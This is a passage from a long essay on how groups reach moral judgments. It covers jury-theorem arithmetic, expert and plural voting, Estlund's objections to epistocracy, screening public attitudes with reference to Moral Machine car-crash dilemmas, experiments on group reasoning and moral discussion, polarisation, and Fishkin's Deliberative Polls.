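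Now suppose the group has misjudged her and she is really at 0.6. Deferring to her gives 60 per cent, while a majority vote gives 64.8. Trusting a false expert therefore loses 4.8 points, while ignoring a real one loses 10.8. If she must be one or the other, deferring is better on average when the chance that she is a real expert is above about 31 per cent. This is a fairly strong argument for deferring to experts wherever the group can estimate p.

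Mill's first limit rules out this gain, because it forbids the expert to outvote the other two. The same happens in an example from Shapley and Grofman, in which two voters are each right 90 per cent of the time and three are each right 60 per cent of the time. Simple majority is right 87.7 per cent of the time. If the two experts decide whenever they agree, and the other three break ties, the group is right 92.7 per cent of the time. But the experts can then outvote everyone else, so under Mill's limit the group would have to accept 87.7 per cent. In exchange for the lost accuracy, the limit protects the group against experts who are mistaken about their own competence or who vote for their own benefit.

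### Errors that voters share

Independence is the least realistic assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but their votes still have common causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), these include shared evidence, concepts and methods, as well as noise or heat in the room. If one voter is wrong because a witness lied convincingly, the others probably believed the same witness.

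Suppose that everyone voting on assisted dying reads the same report on prognoses. Nine times in ten the report is sound, and each voter has a 65 per cent chance of voting correctly. One time in ten it is misleading, and that chance drops to 15 per cent. Each voter is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of a million voters is now right only about 90 per cent of the time, because a misleading report almost always produces a wrong majority.

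The example also shows why rewording the theorem's assumptions does not make it apply. Across all reports, voters are right more often than not, but their votes are not independent. Among the misleading reports, the votes may be independent, but the voters are usually wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest theorem on assumptions they find easier to defend. In it, large crowds can be wrong but still do better than small groups. They add that this restores the importance of education and deliberation, which look unnecessary if a big enough crowd is always right, as the original theorem implies.

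Trained people may share more errors than the public does, because they have read the same books and studied with the same teachers. Ten philosophers who judge independently, each with a 0.9 probability of being right, deserve as much weight as 54 independent ordinary voters, each with a 0.6 probability. If all ten repeat what their supervisor taught them, they deserve only as much as one philosopher, or about five ordinary voters. Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting voters into blocs whose members tend to err together, estimating how often each bloc is right, and weighting the blocs accordingly. This would work if someone could observe which philosophers err together, but in ethics people disagree about which judgments are errors.

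### Competence without an answer key

The same difficulty affects p itself. Shapley and Grofman expect the objection that competence may be impossible to measure, and two of their three replies propose ways to measure it. One is to use track records, such as those of people who predict whether the price of gold will rise tomorrow, but this does not help with moral judgments. Another is to have the voters rate one another and to combine the ratings by a calculation repeated until the results settle. That would measure reputation, so if most members of a group are consequentialists who think poorly of deontologists, the consequentialists will probably receive higher competence scores.

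Their remaining reply suits reflective preferences better. They propose treating the majority choice of an infinitely large population as correct. Here, the correct answer could be whatever the population would choose after careful reflection, and p would be the chance that a person's vote matches it. Of the 100 voters, 40 favour Y before reflecting, and a majority would favour it afterwards. An unreflective voter's p is therefore 0.4, and a reflective voter's is 0.7. Since 0.4 is below one half, the jury theorem implies that adding more unreflective voters makes the wrong result more likely.

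On this definition, p exists even if morality has no right answers independent of what people think. But the definition also means that a minority can never be right, which a moral realist will not accept. Estimating p also requires a representative group of people who have already reflected, and anyone who has such a group could ask it the question directly. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to three options. Shapley and Grofman suggest splitting a larger choice into a series of pairs, but they expect the procedure to affect the result. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the procedure would determine the result completely.

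### Whether people must accept the ranking

Even if someone could measure p, the philosopher David Estlund (2009) would still object to extra votes. He opposes epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* sets out the argument for it, which is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Estlund denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to rule, whereas many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. A doctor may know better than her patient which treatment he needs, but this does not entitle her to force it on him.

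Estlund's principle is that a justification of political power must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Ana might admit that Cleo has studied more philosophy and still deny that this makes Cleo a better judge of whether killing is worse than letting die. If Ana's point of view is qualified, Cleo's extra votes are unjustified, even if Cleo is the better judge. Mill asked only that people understand the grounds for extra votes and be able to see that they were just, which many people could do even if others reasonably refused.

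What the principle permits depends largely on who counts as qualified. Estlund chose the word "qualified" because it has less content than Rawls's "reasonable", so the principle alone does not determine whether someone who rejects every test she would fail has a qualified point of view. One could also object that equal voting lets a majority rule over people who disagree with it. Landa and Pevnick (2019) report that Estlund accepts this but thinks epistocracy adds something worse, an invidious comparison between those who rule and those who must obey.

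His other objection is that educated people may share biases that nobody has detected, even if they are not selfish or malicious. For example, graduates may be used to doctors who listen to them, and so may underrate the risk that a hospital will pressure patients who find it hard to speak up. Researchers can give less weight to rich graduates if there are too many of them, but they cannot adjust for a difference they have not thought to measure. Such a bias could cancel out the benefit of education, and the jury theorem does not help, because adding more graduates adds more people with the same bias.

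Jason Brennan, a defender of epistocracy, concedes part of this in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. He allows that restricting the vote to competent people may be unjust because some qualified people would reject the restriction. But he thinks universal suffrage is also unjust, since citizens have a right not to be at the mercy of an incompetent electorate, and he argues that restricted suffrage is less unjust. A defendant whose jurors slept through the trial has a serious complaint, even if nobody ranked the jurors. The comparison helps Brennan only if the restricted electorate is more competent, which the worry about hidden bias puts in doubt.

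Brennan has also imagined a council whose members must pass an exam, with the whole population deciding what it should cover. People would find it harder to reject a test they had designed themselves. But they might agree on a sensible test of economics and constitutional law and then find that nearly everyone who passed came from similar families.

Other critics of Estlund argue that democrats already make the comparisons he forbids. Anyone who believes that schooling and a free press improve voters' judgment seems committed to saying that a group with more of both judges better, other things being equal. Estlund can answer that other things may not be equal, because the better-schooled group may have a hidden bias. But any group could have hidden biases, including every elected parliament, so if the mere possibility ruled out an arrangement, it would rule out all of them. The possibility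 of bias is a stronger objection to extra votes than to parliaments in general, because the trait that earns people the extra votes could also be the source of their bias.

Landa and Pevnick think we need not choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces rule by the knowledgeable in a way that avoids both of Estlund's objections. They may be right. When voters elect a surgeon such as Zubir Ahmed, he gets a vote on assisted dying that they do not have, but no official has declared him the better judge and they can remove him at the next election. Representative democracy gives a few people the time to study a bill, but it does not train them in ethics, and voters often choose representatives for reasons that have little to do with how carefully the candidates reflect.

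### Screening the public's attitudes

A smaller role for trained people might be easier to justify. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) propose that a group including policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens deliberate about the public's moral attitudes and use them to develop a policy. The policy would then go through the usual democratic process.

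The proposal is a compromise between following public opinion and ignoring it. Majorities have held views about women, race and heresy that nearly everyone now regards as prejudice, so a preference should not become law merely because it is common. But ethical theories conflict, and Savulescu and colleagues point out that many of them, perhaps all, also rest on intuitions, those of a handful of philosophers with unusual lives. Excluding the public would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also note that framing can affect philosophers' intuitions.

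The deliberators work in two main stages. They first screen the data, discarding answers that depend on wording, order or a passing mood. They also check that the respondents understood the question, had time to think and were representative of the whole population, and where possible they compare what people say with what they do. They then test the remaining attitudes against the main ethical theories and principles. An attitude gains support with each theory it fits. The deliberators discard any attitude that conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, however popular it is. When a common attitude fits some theories but conflicts with others, Savulescu and colleagues offer no fixed rule, though the deliberators may give more weight to theories that better reflect public views.

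The deliberators look only for a policy that several theories can support. They do not revise the theories, as a person seeking reflective equilibrium would. This makes their task much shorter, but a bad theory can remain uncorrected however many rounds they hold.

The comparison with behaviour is the most doubtful part of the screening. Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end the pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but more than 90 per cent of women who receive the diagnosis do so. They infer that the surveys are a limited basis for policy. But women who would never end a pregnancy may be less likely to have the test, so the two figures may describe different groups. Behaviour also isn't always closer than a survey answer to a person's reflective preference. If it were, a student at Riverside who judged factory-farmed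 meat unethical but still bought a burger would have to be counted as approving of it.

### Programming a self-driving car

Savulescu and colleagues try out their method on cars that cannot avoid a crash and must, for example, either hit a pedestrian or swerve and endanger the passenger. Their data come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to dilemmas of this kind from millions of people around the world. In decreasing order of strength, people preferred to spare:

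1. humans over animals
2. more people over fewer
3. the young over the old
4. people obeying the law over people breaking it
5. people of high social status over those of low status
6. people of healthy weight over the overweight
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers

The ninth and weakest preference was for the car to stay on course rather than swerve.

Awad and colleagues proposed the three strongest preferences as building blocks for a discussion of machine ethics. Even counting preferences is not simple, because their order varies by region. In a mostly Asian group of countries, for example, the preference for the young was weaker than the preference for the law-abiding. So someone has to decide whether a self-driving car in Japan should follow the world's preferences or those of its own region.

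Letting each car owner choose would not work either. In earlier research, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. But on a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their families at 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them.

At the screening stage, Savulescu and colleagues note that the participants were self-selected and that many were men in their twenties and thirties. This worries them less because nearly half a million people reported their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any of the nine preferences. Participants who read a description of the dilemma also answered much like those who saw a picture. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that the answers are robust and close enough to considered judgments.

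That seems too generous. Comparing participants by age and income cannot show how people who visit a website about car crashes differ from people of the same age and income who do not. Estlund's concern about hidden bias therefore applies to the public's data too. People can also give the same answers whether a question is presented in words or pictures without having reflected on it. The 100 voters might choose X by 60 to 40 in both formats and still choose Y after a month's thought.

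The next step is to compare the preferences with three theories. A Kantian holds that human dignity forbids sacrificing some people's rights for the good of others, and a German government commission similarly ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition. A utilitarian wants to maximize well-being. A contractualist, in the version Savulescu and colleagues use, asks what people would choose if they did not know who in the crash they would be. If the car can save either five pedestrians or one passenger, someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if it saves the five, and a one in two chance if it tosses a coin. The table also includes a preference for saving people without disabilities, from separate research.

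| Preference | Kantian | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against trading lives | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | Plausibly for, if the age gap is large | More deliberation |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Plausibly for, if the disability is very severe | More deliberation and evidence |

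The method works best on the preference for women over men, a widespread preference that it removes for a reason people with very different moral views can accept. The result for numbers is less secure than it looks. Savulescu and colleagues mention a psychological study in which people who did not know their own position often made much the same choices as utilitarians. If the two theories tend to agree whatever the question, their agreement here is weaker evidence than agreement between independent theories would be. A different list of theories might also change the balance, and this one omits virtue ethics, the most common answer in the 2020 survey of philosophers.

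### Judgments that owe less to theory

Savulescu and colleagues use public attitudes partly because a policy needs public support. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues that the public's judgments about cases are better evidence than a philosopher's, even for someone who cares only about moral truth. In reflective equilibrium, judgments about cases are supposed to test principles, but they cannot do this if the person reached them by applying those principles. For example, if a utilitarian applies utilitarianism to conclude that the bystander should push the hiker off the footbridge, that judgment gives utilitarianism no new support.

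In her view, philosophers can hardly avoid this. They know which principle each answer would support, and they may have built a career on one of those principles. They may also be unusually inclined to question an obvious first response. She borrows an analogy from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. Scientists often have observations classified by people who do not know which result the experimenter hopes for, and the public can play the same role in moral philosophy.

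Baderin would ask the public only about cases, not principles. In one study she describes, people rejected the principle that anyone deserves extra rewards for lucky talents, but when given a case of two people who differed only in natural talent, they tended to say that the more talented one deserved more. Baderin takes this as a sign that people were responding to the case rather than deducing an answer from a principle, though a philosopher might see it as confusion. Under her proposal, the philosopher would begin with the majority's judgment of each case and give it less weight the more the public disagreed. The philosopher would then reconcile the cases with principles, which a crowd could not do.

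The obvious objection is that philosophers think about cases more carefully. Baderin replies that researchers can set up good conditions for the public too, by explaining the case, testing whether people understood it and excluding those who did not. If answers differ sharply by social class, researchers can look for self-interest. She also cites the experiments in which order and wording affected philosophers about as much as other people. But that evidence also counts against the idea that philosophers' theories dictate their judgments, because if they did, changing the order of the cases should make no difference. Baderin answers that theory may be one distorting influence among several, which is possible but harder to test.

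Her argument is strongest for unfamiliar cases and weaker for public controversies. Few people have a theory about runaway trolleys, but many have heard from a priest, a party or a newspaper what to think about assisted dying. Their judgments may then follow from a principle as much as a philosopher's do, though the principle is different. Judgments formed without any theory can also be heavily prejudiced, which is why Savulescu and colleagues want to screen them.

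### Who checks the ethicists

Baderin's point about independence exposes a weakness in the screening. Savulescu and colleagues expect the deliberators to remove some attitudes first because those attitudes obviously fail the later comparison with theories. Suppose the public has ten preferences and the theories support six. If the deliberators first discard three of the other four as prejudice, six of the remaining seven fit the theories, and public opinion appears to agree with the theories much more than it does.

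Some of the screening could be blind. A statistician can test whether an answer depends on wording with the options labelled only A and B, so she need not know which theory would benefit from discarding it. The deliberators could publish their rules before seeing any data, and two separate panels could work on the same data to show whether the result is repeatable. But the panels cannot judge blindly whether a preference is a prejudice, because that depends on what the preference is about.

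That judgment can be hard. The preference for saving people without disabilities, for example, may be a prejudice or may reflect a real difference in well-being. Savulescu and colleagues cite research in which disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives, while doctors and the public alike tend to misjudge how they themselves would feel with a disability. An ethicist without a disability has no obvious advantage over the public here. Disabled people know what their lives are like, so a panel without disabled members would be badly placed to decide which attitudes towards them to discard.

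Parliament would provide a further check, since the panel only recommends. But it could overrule the panel to restore a popular prejudice as well as a popular concern. The screening would achieve little if members usually ignored the panel, yet usually deferring to it would give the ethicists more power than Mill would have allowed them. Publishing every attitude the panel discarded, with the reason, would help by letting people who hold the attitude dispute the reason before the vote.

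Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, suggests a role for trained people that requires less trust in them. He distinguishes strong moral experts, who know which moral position is correct, from weak ones, who know several serious positions and can reliably work out what follows from each. He thinks there is no generally reliable way to identify a strong expert, but moral philosophers can still be weak experts and help people by explaining what a position would commit them to. He is writing about what individuals should believe, not how a society should choose its laws, but the same help would be useful to voters.

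Judging what follows from a premise comes closer than anything else in ethics to having answers that can be checked. A deontologist can check whether a conclusion follows from a utilitarian premise without accepting the premise, so philosophers could establish how often a colleague judges such inferences correctly. This skill also suits the 21 voters who failed to notice a conflict in their own views, because an expert could point out the conflict and leave them to resolve it. The expert would still have some power, because he would choose what to point out. An ethicist who opposes assisted dying could show Nadia every awkward implication of allowing it and none of banning it, without making a faulty inference. She would have to hear from someone who disagreed with him to find out what he had left out.

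## Whether the better argument wins in group discussion

If Nadia discussed assisted dying with a group, somebody could tell her what the ethicist had left out. Discussion may also save time, because five people who have each thought about one part of a question can share what they found. But people may change their minds either because they heard a good argument or because the speaker seemed confident and everyone else appeared to agree.

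The philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that only the force of the better argument should decide. He thought a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it, and that people have to find out whether they could by arguing with one another. In his early work he described the conditions for a fair argument of this kind, which he called the ideal speech situation. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express their attitudes, wishes and needs. Neither pressure from others nor their own inhibitions may stop them. Participants must also want to reach an agreement based on reasons, not merely to win.

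Habermas thought that people already presuppose something like these conditions whenever they argue seriously. If a committee sent its disabled members home and then said it had convinced itself that the narrow law was just, most people would doubt that it had really convinced itself.

No real discussion fully meets the conditions. Nadia is driving her bus when the meeting starts, fluent speakers may take up most of the evening, and the caretaker locks the hall at ten. Habermas can reply that an ideal is still useful for criticising real meetings. It is harder to find out whether a meeting close to the ideal lets the better argument win, because someone has to identify the better argument without relying on which side won. Psychologists have therefore tested groups on puzzles with known answers.

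### The card task

The best-known of these puzzles is the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing E, K, 4 and 7. The participant has to say which cards she must turn over to find out whether the four cards follow this rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

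Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number can break the rule, so people need to check the E for an odd number and the 7 for a vowel. The K cannot break the rule because it is a consonant, and the 4 cannot because it is even.

Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the Wason selection task to American undergraduates. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports that 10 to 20 per cent of people solve the task alone, but 70 to 80 per cent of those who discussed it in small groups solved it. Later experiments found smaller but still large gains, such as a rise from 9 to 50 per cent in Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007).

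Discussion can find the right answer more often than voting if a person who has solved a puzzle can convince the others. Suppose each of five people has a 20 per cent chance of solving it alone. A majority will have the right answer only about 6 per cent of the time, since the jury theorem implies that majorities do worse than individuals when voters are usually wrong. But at least one person will have it 67 per cent of the time. If that person can always convince the other four, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins", the group will also succeed 67 per cent of the time.

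In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the card task. Most of them, including specialists, expected discussion to help much less than it does.

### Whether arguments or confidence spread the answer

Group members may follow the person who has solved a puzzle because she sounds more certain than the rest. An earlier experiment on easy mathematical problems, which Trouche and colleagues describe, provides some evidence of this. The more confident member was wrong in 12 pairs, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. If confidence drives discussion, groups will do well only when the people who are right are also the most confident.

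Trouche and colleagues tried to separate the two influences, using other puzzles instead of the card task. In the main one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that nobody can tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. But the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is not. If she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

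In one experiment, people answered the puzzle online and then read a short argument for the opposite answer, written by an earlier participant, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 39 per cent switched to the right one, and nearly all of them could then explain it. None of the 19 people who had answered correctly switched. Among those who started with the wrong answer, the most confident were no less likely to switch than the others.

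The researchers also tested whether people were responding to the argument's reasoning or only to its wording. They changed the question so that the same argument was no longer valid and "cannot be determined" became the correct answer. Only one of the 26 people who had given that answer abandoned it after reading the argument.

Face-to-face groups did better still. Swiss university students first worked on the puzzle alone, and 22 per cent solved it. After they discussed it in groups of three to five, 63 per cent had the right answer. Eleven groups included at least one person who had already solved it, and all eleven adopted the correct answer. In five of them, one person had to convince others who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the person who had solved it was not the most confident member. Three more groups found the answer although every member had started out wrong, so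 discussion can also produce an argument that no member had beforehand.

People retained some of what they learned in these discussions. Working alone afterwards, 39 per cent of the students solved two further puzzles of the same kind. Trouche and colleagues also tested French ten-year-olds on arithmetic puzzles. Children who had heard the right answer from a classmate did about as well on new versions as children who had heard it from the experimenter. This suggests that discussion can supply some of the training that most people lack.

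Among the children, though, solvers persuaded their groups less often on one puzzle. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. He has made €20, but many people answer €10, because they count buying the stamp back at a higher price as a loss. Eight of the 13 groups that included a solver adopted the right answer, compared with 14 of 15 on two other puzzles. Confidence also seemed to matter more on this puzzle. Trouche and colleagues suspect that the solvers had added up the sums correctly but could not explain why €10 was wrong.

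In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that the right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when members could talk to one another. When they could only show one another their answers, it spread little or not at all.

### Why people may reason better together

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber explain these results with their argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to convince others and to judge others' attempts to convince them. Arguments against her own side don't help a speaker convince anyone, so she mostly produces arguments for it. She also has little reason to refine them in advance, because it takes less effort to offer a weak argument and improve it after someone objects. A listener, however, loses something if she believes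 a bad argument and also if she rejects a good one.

Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be "biased and lazy" when they produce reasons (interview with ProSocial World, 2018), but much more objective and demanding when they assess other people's. Someone thinking alone mostly produces reasons. According to Mercier, the more debate and conflict a setting involves, the more assessing reasons outweighs producing them, and the better the outcome.

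If they are right, giving people more time to reflect alone may help less than one would hope. Nadia could spend a free month collecting reasons for the narrow law she already supports, and become more certain without understanding the issue any better. The theory would also help explain how philosophers can hold opposing views for decades, since they are better than most people at finding reasons for what they think. The evolutionary explanation is hard to test directly, but the claim that people judge arguments better than they make them doesn't depend on it.

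That claim has limits too. Trouche and colleagues admit that their results seem to conflict with many earlier ones, in which people judged arguments and evidence by whether they liked the conclusion. They suggest that their argument about Linda was simple enough to produce a flash of insight before anyone thought of objections. Few arguments about assisted dying produce insight that quickly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* adds that discussion helps most when people share a goal but disagree. Moshman himself later wrote that groups can also be less rational than their members.

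### Questions with and without a demonstrable answer

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks from judgmental ones. An intellective task has an answer that people can demonstrate within a shared system of words or mathematics. On a judgmental task, such as choosing the best design for a memorial, nobody can do this. Most real questions fall somewhere between the two. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) gave four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable:

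- The group agrees on the system, such as arithmetic or logic, that settles the question.
- The group has enough information to solve the problem.
- Members who cannot solve it know enough to recognise the solution when they see it.
- The member who has solved it has the ability, the motivation and the time to show the others.

The stamp puzzle fails on the last condition, because the child with the right answer cannot quite show why the other answer is wrong. A moral dispute can fail on the first condition. When Ana argues that killing is worse than letting die, and Cleo argues that only the suffering matters, they have no agreed method of checking who is right. Either may have the better argument, but Cleo cannot lead Ana by steps she already accepts to a conclusion she cannot deny, as a solver in the card task can lead the others.

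When nobody can demonstrate that an answer is correct, as with numerical estimates and other questions of judgment, people tend to give more weight to the more confident speaker. This works tolerably well if confident people are more often right, but nobody knows whether they are in ethics.

Still, parts of a moral question can be demonstrated. A surgeon can show the group how often six-month prognoses turn out wrong. Anyone who thinks clearly can show Nadia that her principle conflicts with the six-month limit, though no one can demonstrate which of the two she should give up.

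This could change the result for the 100 voters. When each reflected alone, X won by 51 to 49 because 21 of them missed a conflict in their own views. Suppose that three in ten voters are practised enough to notice the conflict, and that all 100 talk in random groups of five. Each of the 21 then has about a 76 per cent chance of sitting with someone who can point it out. If everyone who is shown the conflict recognises it, about 16 of the 21 will switch to Y, which will then win by roughly 65 to 35. The same discussion would not resolve disagreements between voters who started from different values.

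### Groups that discussed moral questions

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019), in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, asked 3,288 people at a public event in Buenos Aires to rate the behaviour in four stories from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). In one story, parents hiding from soldiers smother their crying baby so that the soldiers will not find and kill the whole family. In another, a couple choose an abortion in the twentieth week of pregnancy. People then discussed each story in groups of three for up to two minutes, wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one, and rated the story again in private.

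Groups agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and the people at the extremes were less so. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with middle ratings "confident grays". The middle person also had the most influence on the shared rating, and the more confident she was, the more influence she had. The researchers think she acted as a mediator, putting each side's case to the other. In groups that agreed, each extreme member's later private rating also moved towards the other's initial rating.

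A mediator can help a group, but mediation is a different process from "truth wins". When three people start at 0, 5 and 10 and settle on 5, they may have found the most defensible view, or just a number everyone could accept. The researchers did not assess the arguments, and two minutes left little time for any. Some of the convergence may also have happened without discussion, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again. But this cannot explain all of it, because 46 per cent of the people with extreme ratings changed them after discussion, compared with 13 per cent in a separate group of students who rated the stories twice without talking.

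Discussion changed many people's minds, but in both directions, so the average ratings barely changed. The average for abortion went from 5.0 to 4.7 and for the baby from 4.1 to 4.6, and none of the four averages moved by more than 0.7.

Longer discussions of trolley-type dilemmas bring people's private opinions closer together. Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, put 200 people in groups of four to discuss ten dilemmas and agree on a rating for each. After the discussions, the variance of the private ratings within a group fell by about two-fifths, and the average distance between a member's rating and the group's consensus fell by about half.

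People who still agree with their group when they answer privately may not have been convinced by its arguments. In *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019), participants often matched the moral judgment of the others in their group, even when it was one that hardly anyone gives alone, and they did so more often when the issue was ambiguous. Afterwards they generally agreed with that judgment in private too, and reinterpreted the question to fit. So people can come to sincerely hold a view that they first adopted to agree with those around them.

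If the better argument usually won, discussing similar dilemmas should at least move different groups in the same direction, but studies have found shifts in opposite directions. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a 2022 study, recorded utilitarian judgments 53 per cent of the time when people answered by intuition, 44 per cent when they deliberated alone and 37 per cent when they discussed the dilemmas in groups. *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making* also reports that adults chose the utilitarian option less often in a group. But in experiments by Keshmirian, groups of four or five gave more utilitarian answers together than their members gave alone before or after the discussion. The members had endorsed a consensus that they did not fully hold once they were alone again. The studies used different dilemmas and populations, which may explain the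 conflict, but in that case the outcome of discussion depends on things other than the merits of utilitarianism.

Discussion may also leave people too sure of their conclusions. In Buenos Aires, average confidence rose after discussion even in groups that failed to agree. *Moral discourse boosts confidence in moral judgments* (2021) likewise found that hearing a controversial moral issue discussed did not make people less confident, although conciliationists think disagreement should.

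### Groups that move to extremes

When members of a group already lean the same way, they tend to hold a more extreme version of their view after discussing it, a shift psychologists call group polarisation. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie brought together residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and separately residents of Colorado Springs, a conservative one. Small groups from each city discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, and participants recorded their views privately before and after. The Boulder residents became more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, and members of the same group disagreed less with one another than before.

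Sunstein had found something similar with Schkade and Daniel Kahneman in an experiment on mock juries. When jurors individually favoured a severe punishment for a company, their jury tended to be even more severe, and when they favoured a mild one, even milder. But when juries set an award in dollars, deliberation usually raised the amount. In about a quarter of cases the jury awarded at least as much as its harshest member had wanted beforehand, and no average of the jurors' opinions could be higher than that member's figure.

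One explanation for why group discussion can make views more extreme is that people want the group's approval, so each moves a little further in the direction the others seem to admire. People also become more confident in a view when they find that others share it, and more confident people take stronger positions. In either case, irrelevant influences would clearly be affecting their views.

Groups could polarise even if everyone listened carefully and responded only to reasons. Suppose each of five people in Boulder knows two arguments for civil unions and one against, and no two people know the same ones. Once they have shared them, each knows ten arguments for and five against. If all the arguments are equally strong, each person now has five more arguments for than against, rather than one more, and can reasonably become more confident. Five people in Colorado Springs who started with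 two arguments against and one for could just as reasonably become more confident in the opposite view. The conclusion a person reaches would then depend on where she lives, even though nobody in either city has reasoned badly.

Discussion does not always polarise groups. The groups of three in Buenos Aires became more extreme in 41 per cent of their debates and more moderate in 43 per cent, and the moves towards moderation were larger on average. People sat with whoever was nearby, and the opinions within groups were about as mixed as random assignment would have made them. This fits the idea that the mix of people affects whether a group polarises, though the two-minute format also differed from Sunstein's in other ways.

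### Arguments that persuade and arguments that support

An argument supports its conclusion if it gives a good reason to accept it, and it persuades if people accept the conclusion after hearing it. In the Linda puzzle, the arguments that support their conclusions are nearly the same as the ones that persuade. The stamp puzzle shows that a sound argument can fail to persuade, and in politics bad arguments clearly persuade many people.

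In 2019 Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who had tested philosophers on the trolley cases, announced a contest that judged arguments only by how well they persuaded people. Schwitzgebel and other colleagues had found that a moving story about a needy child made people give more to charity, but a philosophical argument apparently did not. He and Cushman therefore invited anyone to write an argument that would. Participants in an online experiment read either one of the leading entries or an unrelated passage, then decided how much of a possible $10 bonus they would give away if they won it.

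People who read the winning entry, by the philosophers Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, donated more than people who had read the unrelated passage. Lindauer and Singer describe trachoma, an infection that gradually blinds children in poor countries, and claim that a $25 gift can prevent a case. They argue that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight if they could afford it, and that a poor child's suffering surely matters more than a thousandth as much as one's own child's. Since $25 is a thousandth of $25,000, they conclude that it is good to give.

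This is a real argument and may be sound. A critic could object that parents would pay so much because they have special duties to their own children, so the sum does not measure how bad blindness is. If the argument works, it also applies to the second child and the hundredth, and supports giving much more than part of a $10 bonus. The donations don't show whether readers followed the arithmetic or felt generous after picturing their own child going blind, and a contest that ranks entries by money raised would reward an entry equally for either effect.

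Researchers could test whether the reasoning persuades people by changing the argument, as in the altered version of the puzzle about Linda. They could raise the price of preventing a case of blindness from $25 to $25,000 and leave the rest of the text alone. The conclusion would then follow only for readers who cared about a stranger's child as much as their own. If people still gave as much, the reasoning probably had little to do with why they gave.

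The same test would be useful on any argument that persuades a discussion group, but someone has to write a spoiled version that everyone agrees is spoiled. This is easy enough when the argument depends on a price or a prognosis. Ana and Cleo could work together to spoil an argument about hospital error rates, but not one about whether killing is worse than letting die, because Ana would think the argument had been spoiled by changes that Cleo thought had improved it.

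## Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample reflects for the public

The groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs moved further apart after talking, probably because each drew its members from a single like-minded city. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the Deliberative Poll, which instead surveys a random sample of the public before and after they receive balanced information and discuss the issue in randomly mixed, moderated groups. The second survey is an estimate of what the whole public would think if everyone had done the same. In *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) describes deliberation as people meeting as moral equals, exchanging reasons and staying open to changing their minds.

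The method deals with the shortage of time by having a few hundred people reflect for everyone, and it gives those people a motive to do so. Nadia has little reason to spend her evenings studying prognoses and safeguards when her vote is one among millions. She has more reason to study them if she is one of 500 people whose conclusions will be published, and if the organisers pay her for the weekend.

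### How the method works

The organisers begin with an ordinary opinion poll of a random sample. Before the participants meet, an advisory committee whose members disagree about the issue checks a briefing document of arguments for and against each option. The participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organisers assign them at random to small groups. In each group, a trained moderator encourages quiet members to speak, raises arguments from the briefing that the group has missed, and gives no hint of her own opinion. The group also agrees on questions for a panel of experts who hold opposing views.

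At the end, the participants answer the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group also answers it both times, but without any briefing or discussion, so that researchers can allow for changes that would have happened anyway, for example because of news events.

A citizens' assembly also brings together a random sample, but its members try to agree on a recommendation. In a Deliberative Poll, nobody votes in front of the others, and the final answers are confidential. This should reduce, though perhaps not remove, the pressure to go along with the group.

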